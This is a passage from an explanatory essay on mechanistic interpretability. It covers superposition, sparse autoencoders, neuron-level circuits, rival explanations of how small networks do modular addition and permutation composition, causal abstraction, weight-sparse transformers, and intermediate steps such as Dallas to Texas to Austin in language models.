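| 1 and 2 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |

Two hidden units store five features without error when only one feature is on at a time. When features 1 and 3 are both on, the network outputs feature 2, which is off, and neither 1 nor 3. So features can share units with little error only if they rarely occur together.

The alternative is to give two features a hidden unit each and always guess the average for the other three. If the features come on independently, the average errors compare as follows:

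| Chance that each feature is on | Five features in a pentagon | Two features stored, three guessed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.030 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.63 |

The pentagon works much better than the alternative when features are rare, but worse once each feature is on more than about a quarter of the time. The paper's trained networks also stored more features as the features became rarer, and the stored features formed shapes such as pentagons and tetrahedra.

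The scheme depends on the nonlinearity at the output. Without it, turning on feature 1 alone would leave outputs 3 and 4 at −1.62 instead of 0. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes more generally that a purely linear network could hardly use overlapping directions without interference.

It would be hard to understand this network by examining its hidden units one at a time. If the first arrow lies along hidden unit 1, that unit's activations for the five features are 1.20, 0.37, −0.97, −0.97 and 0.37, so it responds to all of them. The pentagon could also be rotated to any angle, because the hidden layer has no nonlinearity. According to the paper, this geometry may be partly peculiar to the toy model. Real features are also neither equally common nor independent.

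A shortage of units also can't be the full explanation in image networks. When Bau and colleagues tripled the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 units, more distinct detectors appeared, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few. They suggest that either AlexNet could not separate any more concepts or more concepts would not have helped with the task.

### A second network to find the features

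If a layer stores features as overlapping directions, a longer list of directions might recover them. A sparse autoencoder learns such a list, called a dictionary, from a layer's activations *x*:

*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*₁) + *b*₂), and *x̂* = *W*_d *f* + *b*₁

Training minimises the squared difference between *x* and its reconstruction *x̂*, plus a penalty on the sum of the elements of *f*. This is the sparse coding of Olshausen and Field, applied to activations instead of photographs. The list *f* is much longer than *x*, but only a few of its elements are active at a time. For the pentagon, a dictionary of five elements could give each arrow its own element, so each element would have one meaning.

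*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to about 34 million elements on the middle of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One element responded to the Golden Gate Bridge and another to transit infrastructure. When Anthropic's researchers held the transit element at five times its highest normal activation and asked the best way to get to a shop down the street, the model answered "walk across the bridge" instead of just "walk". The researchers acknowledged that some elements might still mix several meanings, and that their set was probably orders of magnitude short of complete.

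Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce the main results with public dictionaries for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. They could find features and steer the model with them, but the effects depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context. They also had trouble distinguishing features on similar themes.

A deeper problem is that the dictionary depends on the researcher's choices. Leask and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes and found that larger ones contained information missing from smaller ones, but some elements of the larger ones could be broken down further, so no size gave a definitive list. Barez and colleagues list duplicated elements and instability across seeds (the random starting points of training) among the method's known failures.

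The sparseness penalty can distort the list. Suppose "place" and "Texas" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and every text about Texas activates both. Two separate elements incur a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single element pointing along their sum can represent the same text with an activation, and therefore a penalty, of only 1.41. Training can therefore produce a "Texas" element that includes "place", and a "place" element that activates for other places but not for Texas. Researchers call this absorption. A related effect, splitting, occurs when a larger dictionary divides one feature among several narrower elements.

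The dictionary also fails to reconstruct part of *x*. The original network still uses that part, so an account in terms of dictionary elements has to include an error term that nobody can interpret.

Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. The resulting features got about the same automatic readability scores as those from trained transformers. Even random weights give different words different activations, so an autoencoder element can activate for one word or for a group of words that tend to appear together in the text. A readable feature is therefore not, by itself, evidence of anything the network learned. Plate made much the same objection to Elman's averages.

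### Two hundred units for a verb

By 2026, the proposed replacement for units also had serious problems. Arora and colleagues returned to studying units and argued that earlier comparisons had measured them in the wrong place.

Each layer of a transformer contains a small network called an MLP. It expands the incoming activations into a wider set of hidden units, applies a nonlinearity to them, and compresses the result with a linear down-projection. In Llama 3.1 8B, 14,336 hidden units feed 4,096 outputs. Earlier studies of circuits treated the outputs as "neurons". But the nonlinearity acts on the hidden units, which makes them a privileged basis, while the outputs are mixtures of them. The down-projection can spread the effect of one active hidden unit over all 4,096 outputs, and a circuit that has to list them all will be very large.

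The researchers tested subject-verb agreement. The model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars", and "has" to "have" after "The secretary near the cars". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 such pairs to choose the units and 40 new pairs to check them. They ranked the units by their estimated effect on the preference, kept the top ones, fixed all the others at their averages, and calculated faithfulness and completeness.

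Circuits built from the hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the MLP outputs and performed similarly. This closed most of the gap between units and sparse autoencoders.

The rest came from a better way of ranking the units. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a unit's activation step by step from its value on one sentence to its value on the other, and averages the slope of the model's preference along the way. It took ten backward passes here, and it can be noisy in deep networks. The alternative, RelP, needs only one. For a given sentence, it freezes the nonlinear parts of the model at the values they take on that sentence, and calculates

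score = (change in the unit's activation between the two sentences) × (slope of the preference in the frozen model)

The MLP multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, so one correction is needed. If *h* = *ab*, with *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, multiplying each number by its slope gives 2 × 3 for *a* and 3 × 2 for *b*, a total of 12, although *h* is 6. RelP halves the slopes at these points so that the contributions add up to the product. The researchers used the frozen model only to choose the units and ran the final test on the original model.

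With RelP, about 200 hidden units (counting the same unit at two words as two units) gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which matched the sparse autoencoders. The advantage of hidden units over outputs also held when the researchers ranked units without paired sentences, when they set the other units to zero, and in two models from Google's Gemma 2 family.

This makes units a practical place to look for circuits again. Using them requires no second network and leaves no reconstruction error, and the units don't change with the size of a dictionary. Anyone who proposes a new dictionary now has to show that it works better than the hidden units, as Arora and colleagues recommend. But they tested only public dictionaries, and better ones might still give smaller circuits.

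This result doesn't restore the idea that each feature has its own unit. Two hundred units are a lot for choosing between "has" and "have", even if some track the subject and others prepare the verb. Starting from the top 1,000 units, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80 percent faithfulness. They concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily.

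The units in a small circuit do not necessarily have simple meanings. Some look simple, such as a unit in layer 17 that has high activations for plural nouns in several languages, though its automatic description mentions words for "qualities or categories". Another, in layer 19, has negative activations for plural subjects in English and positive ones, less cleanly, for what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. A third has positive activations for the English word "it" and negative ones for various Russian nouns and pronouns. All three help the model choose the verb in these English sentences, but the sentences contain only some of the inputs each unit responds to.

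## Can several algorithms be read into the same network?

There can be more than one explanation of how the units in a circuit of two hundred work together. To find out how well tests can distinguish between such explanations, researchers have gone back to small networks and exact tasks. The task they have studied most is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. Several teams have worked out how networks do this and reached different answers.

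### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised these quickly but began to answer new pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training set, a delay that researchers call grokking.

The trained network places the numbers on circles. Its embedding turns each number *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and the frequency *k* is a whole number. On a 12-hour clock with *k* = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. Then 10 lies at 300 degrees, with a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of −0.87, and 3 lies at 90 degrees, with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1. The network adds the two angles with identities from school trigonometry:

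cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*) = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*) = −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock. The network then gives every candidate answer *c* the score

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

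which is highest for the right answer. With only one circle the right answer barely wins, so the network uses several frequencies and adds up the scores. At *k* = 5, neighbouring hours lie 150 degrees apart:

| Candidate answer to 10 + 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at *k* = 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Score at *k* = 5 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
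| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The answers from 8 to 12 mirror those from 6 to 2. The second circle increases the right answer's lead from 0.13 to 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Most of the network's hidden units work at one frequency each. For 433 of the 512, a formula built from sines and cosines at a single frequency explained more than 85 percent of the variation in activation. When the researchers replaced those units' activations with the formulas, the error rose by only 3 percent. The output weights obtain cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) from a weighted sum over many units, not from any single unit. They use ten such sums, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. The units are feature detectors for waves in the inputs, and the step of adding the angles happens in the ten sums. Erasing any of the five frequencies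 from the scores made the network much worse, while erasing all the others made it slightly better.

### Averaging the two numbers

Rotation requires the network to multiply one input's cosine by the other's. A transformer can do this with attention, which lets one input set how strongly the network passes on information from another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) replaced the attention in some of their networks with constants. These networks still learned to add (here modulo 59), and their embeddings still formed circles, but the networks used a different procedure. The researchers named rotation "Clock" and the new procedure "Pizza".

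Pizza starts by averaging the two points on the circle. For 10 and 3 on the 12-hour clock, the midpoint is ((0.5 + 0)/2, (−0.87 + 1)/2) = (0.25, 0.07). It lies in the direction of 15 degrees from the centre, and doubling that gives 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock again. In general the midpoint is

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The lines for different sums cut the disc into slices. A pair may fall on either side of the centre, but doubling the angle makes the side irrelevant, since 15 and 195 degrees both double to 30.

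ReLU units can approximately double the angle without multiplication, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. Each absolute value takes two ReLU units, because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). For 10 + 3, the horizontal part of the result is 0.25 − 0.07 = 0.18. A similar calculation along axes turned by 45 degrees gives a vertical part of 0.09. Together they give an angle of about 27 degrees, and the nearest hour is 1.

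The weakness of this method comes from the first factor in the midpoint formula. If two numbers lie opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which belongs to every slice. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoints for 10 + 4 and 9 + 3 are both at the centre, although the answers are 2 and 12. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is odd, but nearly opposite numbers still have midpoints close to the centre, which are unreliable. The network compensates with other circles, on which those numbers are not opposite.

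Both kinds of network answer every question correctly, so Zhong and colleagues needed other ways to tell them apart. The first test uses the score of the right answer, which depends on the difference between the two numbers in Pizza but not in Clock. For single circles from a network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula about 75 percent. The second test is to change one number's embedding slightly. Because Pizza averages the two embeddings first, changing either one has the same effect. The similarity between the two effects was 99 percent in the constant-attention network and 33 percent in an ordinary transformer.

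As the researchers gradually restored attention, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched later. Some networks seemed to use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others, and many used neither. Among transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34 percent of one-layer networks and about 10 percent of deeper ones had circular embeddings. The others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers did not work out what those networks did.

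### One template for both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out one procedure, based on the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, on a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 leaves remainder 1 after division by 3, so the answer is 1, 4, 7 or 10. It also leaves remainder 1 after division by 4, so the answer is 1, 5 or 9. Only 1 is on both lists, so it is the answer. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers spaced evenly round the clock.

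A unit with frequency 4 on this clock completes a wave every three hours, so it has the same activation for every number in a coset. A prime such as 113 has no exact cosets of this kind. But a wave of frequency 14 nearly repeats every 8 numbers, because 14 × 8 = 112, one less than 113. A unit that peaks at 0 is therefore almost as active at 8, 16 and 24. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset.

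In their account, a first-layer unit of frequency *f* receives

cos(2π*f*(*a* − *s*)/*n*) + cos(2π*f*(*b* − *r*)/*n*)

and its weight to each answer *c* is proportional to cos(2π*f*(*c* − *s* − *r*)/*n*). Here *n* is the modulus, and *s* and *r* are the numbers at which the unit's two waves peak. The unit is most active when *a* is in the approximate coset of *s* and *b* in that of *r*, and it then favours answers in the approximate coset of *s* + *r*. Units of other frequencies favour other sets, and only the right answer gets strong support at every frequency.

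The account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If *m* frequencies are drawn at random, the right answer leads every other by more than *δm*, with probability at least *ρ*, provided that

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2*ρ*)) / (ln(π/*δ*) − 1)

With *ρ* = 0.9 and *δ* = 0.1, six frequencies are enough for a modulus of 113, and nine are enough for a modulus a hundred times larger. In trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. The formula for first-layer units also fitted ordinary networks and transformers of one to four layers, often closely enough to replace the units without reducing accuracy. Later layers of transformers needed extra terms for the sum *a* + *b*.

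This is good evidence for a shared template, but the name "Chinese remainder" fits it only loosely, because the theorem finds the answer by intersecting exact sets, whereas these networks add up graded support. The researchers had expected networks to use exact cosets where the modulus allows. With a modulus of 66, the networks did prefer exact cosets, but they often learned only one frequency that divided 66, alongside others that didn't.

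The earlier distinction between Clock and Pizza still holds, because the template doesn't specify how the later computation combines the two waves. How they are combined determines whether a network is weak on opposite numbers. Researchers can use the template to estimate how many frequencies to expect, but predicting which sums will fail after damage requires knowing whether the network uses Clock or Pizza.

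### Shuffling five cards

Clock and Pizza describe different trained networks, but two teams have also described the same kind of network differently. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Modular addition is one example, and the 120 ways to rearrange five cards are another. The network they studied takes two rearrangements and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

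Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, interpret such networks using representations. A representation assigns each operation a matrix (a square table of numbers) so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation. On this reading, the network looks up the matrices of *a* and *b*, multiplies them, and scores each candidate *c* by the trace of the matrix for *abc*⁻¹. The trace is the sum along the main diagonal, and it is largest when *abc*⁻¹ changes nothing, which happens when *c* equals *ab*. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), so Nanda's procedure is a special case. In the main network for five cards, two representations accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the scores, and removing the rest did not hurt performance.

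Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers (1 or −1). They found units that test for cosets. One unit, for instance, deals with whether the card in place 5 ends up in place 1. The first rearrangement moves that card to some place *m*, and the second brings the card from some place *m*′ to place 1. The answer is yes only if *m* = *m*′. The unit gives the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and subtracts the value of *m* from the value of *m*′:

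| *m* | *m*′ | Total | Activation after the ReLU | Does the card go from 5 to 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 2 | No |
| 2 | 4 | −2 − 2 = −4 | 0 | No |

If the unit is on, the card doesn't move from place 5 to place 1. If it is off, the card may or may not make that move, and a second unit with all its signs reversed is needed to determine which. Checking all 25 pairs of starting and ending places this way identifies any rearrangement.

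The team tested this reading on 128 trained networks. Reversing the signs of both inputs' contributions left accuracy at 100 percent, as the symmetry of the scheme predicts, and reversing only one reduced it to zero. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which makes a single unit do the work of a pair, lowered the error further, a result that the representation reading does not predict.

Stander and colleagues also explained why the earlier evidence had looked convincing. The trace of a matrix that rearranges five cards is the number of cards it leaves in place. For *abc*⁻¹, this is the number of cards that *ab* and *c* send to the same place, and therefore the number of cosets they share. The scores therefore look the same whether the network computes traces or counts cosets. The entry in row 1 and column 5 of such a matrix is 1 exactly when the card in place 5 goes to place 1, so testing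 for this coset also calculates one entry of the product matrix.

### From an explanation to a proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that joins the two readings. The representation that matters most for five cards uses four-dimensional matrices, which rearrange five evenly spaced vectors, one for each place. A complete circuit has 25 units, one for every pair of vectors. The circuit also has a fixed vector **a**, and the value each unit gives to a place is the product of **a** with that place's vector, so all 25 units use the same five values. The coset reading did not specify these values, which could differ from unit to unit, and the representation reading did not explain how ReLU units could multiply matrices.

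The joint account also explained an old puzzle about why networks learn one representation far more often than another whose matrices are the same size. The smallest set of vectors for the more common one has five members, so a complete circuit needs 5² = 25 units. The other representation needs 10² = 100 units because its smallest set has ten.

To check their explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into a proof about each network's accuracy. A program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates by how much the right answer outscores the others. It then calculates the most that the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. If the right answer leads by 10 and the difference can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also give the right answer. All 14,400 questions are equivalent in the idealised network, so checking one is enough.

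| Basis of the proof | Average proved accuracy, 100 networks | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets alone | 0% | not given |
| Sets of vectors | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The networks behind the average of 50.4 percent fall into two groups. The program proved an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 of the 100 networks, and it proved nothing for about half. Many in the second group did not match the explanation, because their units did not share one vector **a** or because some of the 25 pairs were missing. All the networks fitted both older readings, so the failed proofs revealed differences that had not shown up in those readings.

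The researchers admit that failing to prove an accuracy above zero is weak evidence against an explanation, because they may have allowed for larger deviations than necessary. They are more critical of the interventions. When they repeated Stander's interventions on a network that could not be using the coset procedure as described, the results went in the same direction as Stander's.

### What it means for a network to implement an algorithm

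Causal abstraction is the most general definition of these teams' claim. It treats an algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones, and requires a mapping *τ* from states of the network to values of those variables. An experimenter can change part of the network's state, run the network, and translate the result with *τ*, or translate the change first, make it in the algorithm, and run the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if both procedures always give the same values. Interchange interventions, such as the swaps of the adder's carry, test this condition on sampled pairs of inputs, one pair at a time.

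In the strictest version, *τ* computes each variable from its own group of units, and the groups don't overlap. This works for the hand-drawn adder but not for the modular-addition network, whose cosines are spread over many units. A looser version first transforms each layer's activations *h* with a reversible function *φ*. The experimenter computes *φ*(*h*), replaces the part that stands for the variable, and converts back with *φ*⁻¹ before the network continues. If *φ* is a rotation, this swaps values along directions instead of units.

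Even the strict version doesn't guarantee a single answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units on exclusive-or, which is small enough to check every possible explanation of a given type. They worked in both directions:

- Starting from the network, they listed all the circuits that still compute exclusive-or when everything else is removed. There were many. For any one of these, they found several ways to label the units with logical operations so that each label followed correctly from the earlier ones.
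- Starting from an algorithm, they searched the units for places where it passes every interchange intervention. They tried two different algorithms and found perfect matches for both, each in more than one place.

Part of the reason is that exclusive-or has only four inputs, which gives only 16 pairs of base and source to test. A layer of three units represents the four inputs as four points in three-dimensional space. Unless these points lie in one plane, a flat boundary can separate them into any two groups, so a linear probe could read all 16 possible yes-or-no properties of the inputs from the layer.

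Philosophers of science often accept several explanations of one thing, but usually because the explanations answer different questions or leave out different details. Méloux and colleagues kept both the question and the kind of simplification fixed, so their explanations compete. They leave open whether this matters. Any explanation that helps people predict or control the network may be good enough if that is their aim. Joshi and colleagues recommend stating what they call an equivalence class, the set of explanations that researchers cannot tell apart with the available experiments. Clock and Pizza are in the same class if the experimenter sees only the network's answers, but in different classes if the experimenter also sees the scores.

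### A mapping that does the work itself

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if *φ* can be any reversible function. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, every network then matches every algorithm. Their assumptions include these:

- Different inputs produce different activations in each layer, so no layer loses track of the input.
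- The activations of each layer can, with suitable values, produce every possible output.
- The algorithm and the network give the same outputs when nobody intervenes.

Such a mapping could carry out the claimed algorithm itself. Suppose someone claims that the modular-addition network adds decimal digits and carries a 1. Every pair of numbers produces a different pattern in the hidden layer, so a sufficiently complicated *φ* can identify the pair, work out the carry, and label the pattern with it. When the experimenter swaps the carry, *φ*⁻¹ only has to supply a pattern that leads to the answer the claimed algorithm would give, and the second assumption guarantees that one exists. The claim passes every test, although the carrying takes place entirely inside the mapping. A probe that adds the digits itself has the same problem.

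Sutter and colleagues trained mappings between language models with random weights and an algorithm for completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. The mappings achieved 100 percent accuracy on interchange interventions. The team also found near-perfect mappings for small trained models that cannot do the task. On another task, earlier work with simple mappings had found that the first layer matched the algorithm best, but this difference between layers disappeared with more powerful mappings.

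They do not recommend always using linear mappings, even though these avoid the problem, because there is growing evidence that networks encode some features nonlinearly, and a linear mapping would miss those. But without the restriction to linear mappings, they see no principled way to balance a mapping's complexity against its accuracy, a problem they call the non-linear representation dilemma. One of their results suggests that the complexity needed is itself informative, since simpler mappings were enough for a perfect match as training went on.

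### Automata and rocks

This argument goes back to the 1990s, when researchers extracted finite automata from recurrent networks. Barez and colleagues regard that work as a forerunner of today's search for circuits. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them as each symbol arrives. To extract one, a researcher divides the space of hidden activations into regions, treats each region as a state, and records which region follows which.

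John Kolen objected in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that the resulting automaton may be an illusion created by the measurement. Hidden activations vary continuously, and two that start in the same region can drift apart until they behave quite differently. For example, a value might double at each step and drop the whole-number part, so that 0.6 becomes 0.2. If its range is split into a low half and a high half, "low" has no fixed successor, because 0.2 goes to 0.4, which is low, and 0.3 goes to 0.6, which is high. Smaller regions don't help, because doubling always stretches one region over two. Yet if the regions are so small that each contains only one observation, every region will appear to have exactly one successor, and the researcher will get an automaton that the system doesn't follow.

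Hilary Putnam made a more extreme claim in 1988, arguing that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton. A rock, for example, passes through a series of slightly different physical states. To make it implement an automaton that alternates between A and B, we call its first, third and fifth states "A" and its second, fourth and sixth "B". David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a system implements an automaton only if it would also have followed the automaton's rules from another state or with another input, whereas Putnam's labels cover only the states the rock actually passed through.

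Chalmers found that this requirement was not enough. Any object that contains something like a clock and a dial can meet it for automata without inputs, if its states are labeled cleverly enough. A stronger requirement is that the automaton's state have several components, each corresponding to a separate part of the object.

Causal abstraction meets Chalmers's first requirement because interchange interventions test counterfactuals. The strict version, which assigns each variable a separate group of units, also meets the second. The second requirement fails if *φ* is unrestricted, because *φ* can then scramble a whole layer before dividing it into parts, which makes the trivial matches possible again.

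### Four ways to narrow the choice

The most direct reply to the theorem is to restrict the mapping. In Nanda's network, the ten weighted sums that the output weights use are linear, and the researchers found them in those weights without fitting a mapping to the answers. Removing everything else from the hidden activations halved the error, while removing only the ten sums made the network do worse than guessing uniformly among the 113 answers. There is no such short list for a random network or for the claim about carrying. But Clock and Pizza both start from the same linear circles, so the restriction doesn't distinguish between them. And anyone who accepts only circles can't interpret the two thirds of Zhong's one-layer networks that didn't form any.

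Requiring a short description also rules out mappings that amount to a lookup table, since a table for addition modulo 113 has 12,769 entries and Nanda's account needs only five frequencies and a few identities. Length alone can favour a false account, though. The Clock formula is shorter than the Pizza formula, which multiplies it by a further factor, but it is wrong for the constant-attention network. Proofs can test an explanation for both accuracy and length, because a good explanation should give a guarantee that is close to the network's true accuracy and faster to check than trying every input. Wu and colleagues report that Yip and others did this for modular addition in 2024 by treating the ReLU units as approximating an integral.

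A third requirement is that the explanation predict the results of interventions that weren't used to construct it. For modular addition, this test clearly distinguishes Pizza from Clock. Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from the embeddings. Pizza implies that the damaged network should fail on pairs whose numbers lie nearly opposite each other on the remaining circle, while Clock implies that the difference between the numbers should not matter. Accuracy fell to zero at particular differences in the constant-attention network but was the same at every difference in the ordinary transformer. A flexible mapping fitted to interchange interventions makes no prediction about this experiment. However, a few successful predictions shouldn't be relied on, since the interventions on the rearrangement networks gave similar results for a network that didn't fit the explanation.

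The last requirement is stability, meaning that the same account should hold when the network is retrained from different random weights. For modular addition, accounts that include more detail are less stable. The approximate-coset template held across architectures and starting weights. Whether a network learned Clock or Pizza depended on its width and attention strength, and the particular frequencies are largely a matter of chance. Chughtai and colleagues found the same pattern for groups in general. Their networks all used one family of representations, but which ones a network learned, and how many, varied from run to run.

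Stability across training runs is therefore a sensible test for claims about what training tends to produce, but a claim about one network can fail it and still be correct, because that network may be doing something unusual. The network that told a T from a C learned four different detectors in different runs, and each description was correct for the run it came from.

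## Do units in large language models act as readable steps?

A language model uses the same units for code, geography and arithmetic, whereas a network trained only to add on a clock or rearrange cards can devote all its units to that task. Each unit in a language model also connects to thousands of others, so researchers looking for a step must first work out which few connections matter for the task. This is much easier if the network has few connections to begin with.

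### A language model with hardly any connections

In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI described language models of this kind in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code so that nearly every weight ended up at zero. After each training step, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept every weight at first, then steadily fewer over the first half of training. A weight set to zero could become nonzero again if a later update made it one of the largest. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

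The researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average activation. They counted a circuit's nodes and edges. A node is a hidden unit, a single channel in an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

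One task is to close a string with the right quotation mark. Python accepts single or double marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works as follows:

1. The opening mark activates one channel of the residual stream if it is single and another if it is double.
2. In the first MLP, one hidden unit detects a quotation mark of either kind. A second unit tells the kinds apart, and its signal is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
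3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from there to the current position.
4. The copied signal raises the score of the matching closing mark.

For the third step, an attention head computes one number, the query, at the current token and two numbers, a key and a value, at every token so far. The head multiplies the query by each key and gives each token a share of its attention in proportion to *e* raised to that product. It then multiplies each value by its token's share and adds up the results. Suppose the query is 8, and the key is 1 at the opening mark and 0 at 20 other tokens. The opening mark's share is *e*⁸ / (*e*⁸ + 20) = 2,981 / 3,001, or about 0.99. If the value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs about 0.99 or −0.99.

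Both hidden units are feature detectors and also steps. The first determines where the attention head attends, and the second supplies what it copies. The circuit is sufficient, because it closed strings almost perfectly on its own, and necessary, because performance collapsed when the researchers removed it. Across the tasks, circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one without the restriction on its weights) that predicted code equally well.

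A second circuit shows how such an explanation can predict mistakes. To close a list, the model must write one bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested inside another. An attention head gives every token the same share, so it computes the average of an "open bracket" signal over the text so far. A later head writes two brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.07:

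| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets written | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | One | Yes |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two | Yes |
| Flat list after a comment containing a stray bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two | No |
| Long nested list | 2 | 50 | 0.04 | One | No |

The researchers predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit, and the complete model made them.

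According to Gao and colleagues, weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day each. Even in the quotation circuit, some nodes respond to other things elsewhere in the training data. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted. A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted one at a time, far more than in dense models.

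Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to understand an existing dense one. They trained the two to correspond, using small networks that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect.

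### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues looked for steps directly in an ordinary dense model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They gave it 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas, then recall that its capital is Austin. Texas does not appear in the question, so a unit that represents it could be holding an intermediate result.

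For the Dallas question, the researchers ranked units by estimated effect using their method, RelP, and found 257 with a large influence on the answer. They picked 23 of these with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "Dallas", "state", "capital", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The "Texas" group has only two units. The labels are approximate. For example, one "Dallas" unit's description is mainly about Houston, and one "say Austin" unit's description is about words ending in "un".

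They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" units made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing any other group except "state" also changed the model's top answer, in a way that fitted the group's supposed role.

For most of the 50 questions, changing the activation of one "say a capital" unit in layer 23 could switch the answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". We would expect this if the unit helps turn a state into its capital, because without that step the intermediate result becomes the answer. Huang and colleagues had found no single unit with such an effect in GPT-2 XL.

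A more specific test is to replace Texas with another state and see whether the model names that state's capital. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had already run this test on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using learned features instead of units. They trained a second network, related to a sparse autoencoder, whose 30 million features stand in for the model's MLP units. The "Texas" features were active on the Dallas question. When the researchers suppressed them and activated the "California" features from a question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

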